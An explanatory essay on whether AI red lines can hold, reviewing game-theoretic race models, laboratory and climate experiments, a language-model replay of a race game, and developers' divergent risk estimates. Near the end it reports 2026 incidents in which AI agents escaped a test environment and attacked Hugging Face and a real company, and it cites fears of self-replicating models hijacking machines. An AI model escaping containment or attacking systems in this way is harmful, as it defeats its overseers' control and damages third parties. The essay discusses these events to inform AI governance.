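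For α = 0.30, β = 0.20, g = 0.5, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15%, their formula gives the longest lag at which joint pacing is still an equilibrium:

| Hazard per year | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Only racing | None |
| 5.5% | Both | 6 months |
| 6% | Both | 1 year |
| 7% | Both | 2 years |
| 10% | Both | Almost 6 years |
| 20% | Only pacing | Any length |

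Secrecy thus does the most harm when the firms only just prefer pacing. In that case, a one-year lag can undo an agreement that would hold under full transparency. With any lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium outcome at every hazard level, though Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding test for equilibrium here than they do without a lag. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example to an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models.

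The model probably understates the problem for red lines on AI behaviour, because it treats AI systems as harmless until they are deployed. A system that copied itself out of a laboratory would do so before anyone had released it.

Restraint is also harder when firms cannot reverse it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models firms that cannot restart development once they stop. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they can monitor each other only imperfectly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

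### A pause between countries, month by month

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a race between two countries, one six months ahead. The simulation starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from start to end. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe in the simulation is 80%. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months and to 27% if both do.

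The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. A mutual pause has no such limit, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. In this simulation, the agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, since a mutual pause is only two percentage points safer than a unilateral pause of the same length.

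Most of the reduction comes from safety research during the pause. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the danger at every later level of capability, and a year of ordinary safety work cuts it to 36% of what it would have been. A leader that pauses alone also moves its research computing power to safety, which by Gan's formulas roughly doubles the rate of learning and cuts the later danger to about a ninth. The reduction is large because nearly all of the danger still lies ahead when the pause begins. A pause by the leader alone is so effective because the leader's own systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of danger in the race.

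The figures depend even more on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the end of the period makes both countries' systems safe, perhaps through some defensive intervention. If the follower instead continues to its own finish, the probability of catastrophe is 99% in the race, 94% with the leader's 12-month pause, and 79% rather than 7% with a 24-month mutual pause. The starting figure, a 75% risk for the leader at full speed, is also a judgement, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

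The "clock" of the title refers to a separate result that doesn't depend on how the simulation ends. During a mutual pause, capability stands still but computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader would then have less than half as long to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed.

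Gan adds a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs to this timetable. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors have a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time for the other country to race too, the expected payoff from breaking out is about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, so a country gains nothing by cheating. Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection, though about two-thirds of any breakouts would still succeed.

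As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which raises the cost of monitoring. In the example, after 18.9 months this cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can be sustained until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. A two-month delay in restarting moves the 18.9-month limit up to month 10.9. Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

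### What information does to risk-taking

Fudenberg and Koh argue that openness about capability helps restraint, while in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors it can make a leader drop its precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain part of the difference in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They keep Armstrong's trade-off between precaution and performance but let luck affect who wins. They call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning by more.

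When states learn a rival's capability, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they find they are close. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own. When the outcome depends heavily on capability, the second effect can be stronger, which makes public knowledge more dangerous. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this switch happens when a lead of 7% of the full range of capability gives roughly a 65% chance of winning. They also find that states take less care when the eventual loser's work can cause a disaster too, because neither state then gets the full benefit of its own precautions.

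Their historical cases, one for each combination of openness and gap between competitors, illustrate the model more than they test it. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close contest and made the United States hurry to launch its own satellite. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match a programme whose progress they could not see.

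*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which states see each other's knowledge at every stage and can wait until they understand a technology better. Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the trailing state is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. A fairly capable state that trails a very hostile rival gambles on an unsafe version instead, so the danger falls as the gap closes. An inspector who reveals a gap could therefore reduce the danger between some rivals and increase it between others.

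Stafford and colleagues also show how restraint based on fear can disappear as technology improves. In one of their examples, when each use of the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can. Above about 20%, in the safest equilibrium, both wait while one is ahead. So a safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could make a disaster more likely overall. When the incentive to cut corners is intermediate, each state holds back only if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game.

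### What self-enforcement requires

A red line can enforce itself in these models only if firms can see when a rival crosses it. If the rule is that a person must approve each step of self-improvement, an inspector might report that a rival broke it without revealing how far the rival has progressed. An inspector could hardly do the same for a limit on the pace of development, because that limit restricts capability itself.

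The response must also be quick and must hurt the developer that crossed the line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the other developer responds by racing. This suits a red line that slows everyone down, such as a ban on letting models improve themselves without approval, because if one developer crosses it, the other can too. Racing makes little sense for a ban on helping people build biological weapons, because a developer would not punish a careless rival by weakening its own safeguards. Such a line needs some other sanction. Under a grim trigger, there would also be a permanent race if rivals mistook a single accidental escape of a model for a deliberate crossing.

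Rewards can sometimes replace threats. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear inspectorate, models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when technological leadership is very valuable, whether it is depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Finally, both sides must think the hazard is high, though Gan's results suggest it can be too high for cooperation. When Gan puts the simulation's own risks into the agreement game, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a race that carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it. Six months of safety research make the leader's threat to race credible, but cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fudenberg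 and Koh's firms do not face this problem at high hazards, probably because racing alone brings them gradually rising profits, whereas an unanswered breakout in Gan's game wins complete strategic control.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms estimate the hazard to be the same. With the invented values used above, a firm that estimated it at 3% a year would gain by abandoning joint pacing, even if its rival estimated it at 20%.

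## Laboratory experiments and simulated races

The models described so far assume that each side works out and plays its best reply. Experiments can test whether people do this, though only with small sums of money at stake. Few experiments simulate an AI race, and the experiments below in which a disaster strikes a whole group come from research on climate change.

### A race in which only the winner is at risk

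In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and had each play a company in a race for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, knowing each other's earlier choices. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more points in that round. Two Safe players got 1 point each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

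The winner could then lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their small payoffs from each round and faced no such risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

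The game's payoffs make the first failure surprising. The table gives the expected total for a player who never changes course in a race of average length, which is nine rounds, along with the share of Unsafe choices that people actually made from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
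| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56% |

Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − risk). At a 10% risk, the Unsafe players do slightly better than the Safe ones, with about 61 points each. At 60% they can expect about 27 points each, less than half the Safe score, and at 90% about 7.

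If players had to pick one policy for the whole race, the 60% and 90% versions would both be assurance games. To make staying Safe the better choice, a player would need to be at least 68% sure that their rival would stay Safe in the 60% version, but only 3% sure in the 90% version. Yet participants chose Unsafe equally often in both.

They may have had a better reason than the table suggests, because they could change course at any time. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice brings only a 10% risk of a setback, so the expected total is about 99 instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always playing Safe is never an equilibrium when players can change course. Their race therefore resembles a red line that developers can cross a little at a time, the kind that seemed hardest to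 keep in the two-superpower model.

In an unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607 in a logistic regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no choices), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Their preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gives a coefficient of only 0.28, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless anyway.

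The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than the results support. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. But this effect is barely significant, and it is not significant when the regression leaves out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Being behind may well have sustained unsafe play, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that players responded to their rivals.

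The 10% group is also a weak comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing the first results. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups, and its higher rate of Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in the regressions that control for nationality and other traits. No group raced without a rival, so the experiment did not measure how much of the recklessness came from competition.

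The experiment's main limitation for red lines is that a reckless winner could lose its own earnings, but the risk did not extend to its rival. In the worked example with two developers, a rival's crossing weakened a developer's reason to stay behind the line, because the catastrophe might then happen anyway. In the experiment, a rival's Unsafe choice did not change a player's own risk, so a player who copied it was presumably protecting its place in the race. People will evidently run a large private risk to avoid losing, but the experiment did not test whether a danger to both players would have restrained them.

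### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race in August 2026 with language models as the players. In each round, a model received a description of the race and answered Safe or Unsafe, while ordinary software kept score. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against copies of themselves. Pham and colleagues compared 60 records of play per model with 340 from the human experiment.

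Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but similar averages could come from different patterns of play. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort all the records by similarity in their sequences of moves, which produced eleven groups. People appeared in all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

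The models' choices also depended on different factors. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people's choices hardly differed between the two. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every level of risk. The rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for people, but it was nearly useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's.

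Instructions had a much larger effect. For the models tested this way, changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-loving raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they played. Whoever writes the prompt can largely determine a model's choices in this race, so those choices are a poor guide to what a company's managers would do.

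It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues audited a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with two arbitrary letters, its choices depended on which letter stood for which word. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. If developers ever left such decisions to AI agents, the results would give reason to doubt that agents from different companies would interpret a rival's behaviour the same way. They are weak evidence about whether a shared fear of catastrophe restrains developers now.

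### When everyone loses together

Experiments on climate change add a loss that falls on the whole group. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether people would pay to prevent such a loss. A later paper, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, describes their design. Each member of a six-person group received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

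An equal share of the target is €20 per player. When the risk is 90%, players keep €20 each if everyone pays this share, but can expect to keep only €4 each if nobody pays. At 50%, they can expect €20 each either way, so paying brings no average gain. At 10%, they do better to pay nothing and expect €36 each. The players' financial interest therefore clearly favours reaching the target only when the risk is 90%.

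Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the risk of losing their remaining money was 90%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people paid more when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly fell short. This is the worst way to fail because members have already paid and may still lose the rest of their money.

This result is a problem for supporters of red lines who rely on shared interest. At 90%, each member stood to gain €16 from success, and everyone knew the target and the odds. Unlike AI developers, members could not profit from getting ahead of one another. Yet about half of the groups failed. They were apparently in an assurance game with too little trust, so their shared interest did not make an agreement redundant.

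In a later experiment of the same kind, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. These messages kept cooperative players paying when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on players who were determined to let others pay.

### Known and unknown thresholds

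Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg varied whether players knew where the dangerous threshold lay and how bad the disaster would be. When players knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made cooperation "virtually assured", and they did much better than Milinski's groups. Cooperation survived when players were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

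Milinski's game can be adapted to show why. Suppose five members have each paid €20 of their €40 into the fund, and the sixth is deciding whether to do the same. If the target is known to be €120, and missing it carries a 90% risk of losing whatever money is left, the sixth keeps €20 for certain by paying and an expected €4 by refusing. Now suppose the target could be anything from €60 to €180, with every value equally likely. If the sixth pays, the fund holds €120, which is enough half the time, so the risk of loss is 45% and the sixth can expect to keep €11. If the sixth refuses, the fund holds €100 and the risk rises to 60%, but the sixth has €40 at stake and can expect to keep €16. Refusing is now the better choice, although all six would still prefer everyone paying (€11 each) to nobody paying (€4 each).

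When the threshold is known, a single contribution can decide whether the disaster happens, but when it is uncertain, a contribution only shifts the odds a little. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), which summarises later experiments, reports the same collapse in cooperation under uncertainty, though groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024), groups in some experiments did better when they knew the odds of each possible threshold, while in others knowing the odds had no significant effect.

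### Whether a red line can stand in for the threshold

Nobody knows exactly how capable an AI system must be before it becomes catastrophic, but governments could agree on a line well short of the likely danger. The experiments do not by themselves show that such a line would work like a known threshold. The players held back to avoid the disaster that crossing the threshold would trigger, and agreeing on a line does not make crossing it disastrous.

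In the adapted example, suppose all six members agree to treat €120 as the target while the true one stays unknown. The sixth member can still expect €16 by refusing and €11 by paying, so that member still prefers to refuse. The agreement therefore needs a penalty to replace the deterrent that a known disaster threshold would provide. A fine of more than €5 for paying less than €20 would be enough. In a longer game, the others could threaten to stop paying too, much as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model respond to a breakaway by racing. The agreed figure helps with both penalties, because everyone must know what counts as a breach before anyone can impose a fine or carry out a threat.

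Some red lines probably lie closer to a real threshold than others. Once a model has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, the developer may be unable to recall it, so the danger jumps at a point that people can identify in advance. The danger from help with biological weapons rises as models give better advice, with no obvious point where it jumps, and each developer can tell itself that its next model is only slightly more helpful than the last. If the climate experiments are a guide, shared fear alone should be better at keeping developers to a ban on self-replication than to a limit on weapons advice.

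Barrett and Dannenberg's other result is more encouraging, since it suggests that developers can agree to avoid a catastrophe without knowing how bad it would be. But their players all faced the same uncertainty, whereas developers may disagree about the risk.

### What promises achieve

Charness tested whether promises can raise confidence by having students in Barcelona play ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. One player in each pair could send a written note stating which option they planned to choose. Both players earned the most if both chose the risky option.

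In the least risky of his three assurance games, a player should take the risk only if they are at least two-thirds sure that their partner will, the same confidence a developer needed in the worked example at L = 50. Both players took the risk in 21% of pairings without notes and 84% with them. Notes worked just as well in the other two games, which required confidence of five-sixths and seven-eighths. Across all three games, players who promised to take the risk did so 94% of the time, and their partners trusted them just as often.

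Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma. Senders still promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 12% of those who promised kept their word, and only 10% of their partners cooperated. The students therefore had no general reluctance to break a written promise.

When senders had to choose their move before writing the note, play was unpredictable and differed little from play without notes. This supports Farrell's suggestion that the order matters.

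An earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues (1997), which Charness reviews, found promises less reliable. Its design is closer to a treaty because both players sent messages. In one game, each player wanted the other to take the risk regardless of what they planned to do themselves, which is the basis of Aumann's objection. Even after both had promised to take the risk, players did so only half the time, compared with 96% in a similar game without that feature. Charness's high success rates may therefore overstate how well an agreement among developers would work.

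*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, by Duffy and Feltovich, compared messages between players with information about what a partner had done in the previous round, in an experiment that included a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Messages worked better when the game gave players a reason to keep their word, and information about the previous round worked better when it did not. For red lines that a developer would gain by crossing, inspectors' reports should therefore work better than signed commitments.

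### Role-playing the race

Laboratory games leave out nearly everything that companies and governments can do besides cooperate or refuse. Role-playing exercises restore some of these options, but with less experimental control. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues review 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams played states and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. Each team had its own victory conditions, but the rules included outcomes in which everyone lost.

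In the simulations, the companies generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own plans. Teams usually cooperated only after a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

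The game's results are weak evidence about real developers. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they decided the outcomes of the teams' actions during play. They then identified the recurring patterns themselves, with written notes for only 17 of the 43 sessions. In at least 25 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players understand the subject, but they also arrive with firm ideas about how AI companies behave and may act out those ideas when told to play a technology company.

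## How far developers disagree about the risk

In the climate game and the AI race experiment, the researchers told every player the odds of disaster. Nobody can tell developers the odds they face, so each must estimate them itself. If those estimates differ enough, an agreement can fail even between developers who fear the catastrophe equally.

### One low estimate is enough

In the worked example with two developers, suppose that each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The first accepts the original probabilities, 10% if one developer crosses the red line and 12% if both do. The second thinks the true figures are 2% and 2.4%. Each calculates its expected payoffs from its own estimates:

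| Developer | Both hold | It crosses alone | It holds alone | Both cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (10% and 12%) | 6 | 0 | −8 | −7 |
| Optimist (2% and 2.4%) | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2.6 |

The optimist gains 2 by crossing if the pessimist holds and 2.6 if the pessimist crosses, so it crosses whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would hold if its rival did. But it knows what the optimist believes, so it expects the optimist to cross. Holding alone would then give it −8 and crossing would give it −7, so it crosses too.

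The optimist has the same payoffs as a developer that would lose only 20 at the original probabilities. As before, its promise would change nothing, and inspectors would only confirm the pessimist's fears. A penalty of just over 2.6 for crossing would make the optimist hold, and the pessimist would then hold too. So two developers that consider a catastrophe equally bad may still need a rule if they disagree about how likely it is.

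The optimist would be better off under that rule even by its own estimates, with a payoff of 6 instead of 2.6. It therefore has a reason to sign a red line that it considers overcautious, provided the line binds its rival. But this result depends on the example's payoffs, in which a joint race earns each developer less than joint restraint even without a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits grow fastest when both firms race, and a firm with a low enough estimate of the hazard would oppose the rule.

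Evidence could sometimes replace the penalty. If it raised the optimist's 2% to just over 4%, and its 2.4% in proportion, the optimist would prefer to hold as long as it was almost certain that the pessimist would hold too. Their risk estimates would still differ by a factor of more than two.

Doubt about a rival's beliefs can also help. The pessimist needs only a one-in-seven chance that its rival will hold back, so it gives up only when it is nearly sure that the rival is an optimist. An executive who publicly dismisses the danger may therefore do harm by removing that doubt.

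### The unilateralist's curse

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is optimistic about the risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this is a problem even among agents who care only about the common good. In their model, each agent goes ahead with an initiative if it judges that the initiative would do more good than harm overall, but each judgement contains a random error.

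Suppose that crossing some red line is truly worth −1, and that each developer estimates this value with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer crosses if its error is above +1, because its estimate is then positive. The probability of this is 16% for any one developer. The probability that at least one crosses is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten. Those that cross sincerely think that crossing is worthwhile, and on average they estimate its value at about +0.5.

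These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. But developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they probably share some mistakes. If half the variance in each error came from a common source, the probability that at least one of five crosses would fall to about 41%. If all five made the same error, the probability would be 16%, but if one crossed, all five would.

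Shared sources can also make agreement look more reliable than it is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. The middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human researchers give. Kauk thinks the estimates probably come from the models' training data, which includes published expert surveys.

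Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. If five developers with independent errors acted on the average of their estimates, they would wrongly cross the line about 1% of the time. The figure would be about 3% if they took a majority vote and 16% if one developer decided for all five. Developers that cannot communicate could each demand a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model with four agents, raising the threshold from zero to 1, the best value, cuts the probability of a wrong crossing from about half to about 9%.

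A red line is a remedy of this kind because it requires a developer to act as the group has decided, even if the developer still disagrees. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought".

Two online essays object to the argument. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* rejects the idea that the curse applies to agents regardless of how they reason. Bostrom and colleagues largely accept this, since their higher threshold is how a rational agent would correct for the curse. But a developer will make this correction only if it suspects that it is the most optimistic of the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history may not favour conformity, because much progress began with people whom their contemporaries opposed. This is a good objection to a general presumption against acting alone, but a weaker one to a short list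 of prohibited acts, especially irreversible ones.

The model leaves out profit, which would make crossing the line even more likely. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an agreement, as in the Geneva weapons talks or the UN Security Council (an example from Bostrom and colleagues). So the disagreement that makes a red line useful also makes it harder to adopt by consensus.

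### What researchers and developers say

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest results, published in September 2026, come from answers given in December 2024. In the main question, it asked researchers how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

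Kauk reports that in the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. The agreement in the example broke down over a much smaller gap, between 2% and 10%.

Researchers also disagreed about which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In the latest round, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

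These answers are an imperfect guide to developers' beliefs. About one in ten invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it sampled from. The question also covers the total danger from AI, but the relevant amount for a red line is the danger one developer adds by crossing it. Someone who puts the total at 20% may think that amount is tiny.

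Estimates differ considerably when experts are asked other questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But "catastrophic" started just above a million deaths or $10 billion in losses, so a catastrophic outcome could fall far short of extinction.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who speak soberly to the press admit their fear in private. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had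 but were racing anyway.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that current models pose no such threat, but that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Several colleagues and rivals have also given estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own estimate "ridiculously high". The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) record the conditions attached to two other estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a second-hand list, from August 2025, of estimates by the best-known people in the industry, whose entries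 define "doom" differently.

| Person | Outcome and conditions | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not specified | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not specified | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
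| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Doom" | Not specified | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Doom" | Not specified | 10–30% |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | "Doom" | Not specified | Under 0.01% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Williams's figure assumes that nobody slows the race, so it is partly a prediction about other people's conduct, and he could accept a much lower figure in a world with working red lines. But differences in definition are unlikely to explain why Amodei's and LeCun's estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

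Other chief executives have indicated their views without giving a number. In September 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. JawaPos' *Usai Tolak Perlambatan AI, Zuckerberg Salip Michael Dell sebagai Orang Terkaya Keempat* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported Amodei's call to pace development, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

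### Who builds, and what they want to believe

The people who build AI may not be representative of everyone who has thought about its risks, because someone who thinks a technology is too dangerous to build will usually not build it. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to carry out an initiative has the same problem, since it leaves out anyone who judged the initiative harmful early on and so never acquired the means.

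Coxon's departure is an example, as is that of Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. When such people leave, the average estimate of the risk among those who remain falls, even though nobody has changed their mind. Some evidence also suggests that the heads of the leading companies hold unusual views. Portfolio describes a panel of experts whose median member expected much less progress than those executives did, though this difference is about speed and not directly about danger.

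An audience at Harvard shows more clearly how far selection can shift a group's opinion. People who chose to attend a public event on existential risk from AI gave a median estimate of about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to changes in the wording, answer format and date. A company that builds AI could select just as strongly for confident people as this event did for worried ones.

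The table of estimates counts against a simple version of this argument, since several people with high estimates work for developers. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Developers therefore attract both people who think the danger is small and people who think it is large but expect to reduce it from inside. Nobody has measured the proportion of each. Nanda's remarks come from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its subjects through its own contacts and interviewed disproportionately many safety staff. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

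Developers' beliefs about the risk may also follow their interests, as many bankers' beliefs did before 2008. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that senior people at the companies see themselves as the good side and believe that stopping would make matters worse. Their interests could have led them to this view, but people who reached it honestly would also be likely to take such jobs, so Kokotajlo's account doesn't show which explanation is right.

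Insiders recognise the financial pressure. Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

Some statements run against the speaker's financial interest. Yeni Akit carried a report that Anthropic plans to warn prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" before it sells shares to the public. That warning may also serve the company's interest, because a company that discloses a risk is harder to sue over it later.

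Motivated belief would be worse for a red line than ordinary error. Random errors can make a developer's estimate of the risk too high or too low, but motivated belief tends to make it lowest when the developer has the most to gain from crossing the line. More evidence may not persuade such a developer, but a penalty makes crossing less attractive whatever the developer believes.

### Whether shared evidence brings estimates together

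These disagreements may persist even as evidence accumulates. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people cannot continue to disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs, know each other's current estimates, and know that they are all rational. Public incidents and shared evaluations might bring developers closer to meeting these conditions, but they do not give developers the same prior beliefs.

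In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. In one, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an outside firm's evaluation, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. Amodei and Zuckerberg therefore had much the same public evidence when each took a position in September.

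Kommersant's *Politico* reported that Amodei feared a swarm of uncontrolled models might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked the industry to slow down together and give outside evaluators extensive access to its systems.

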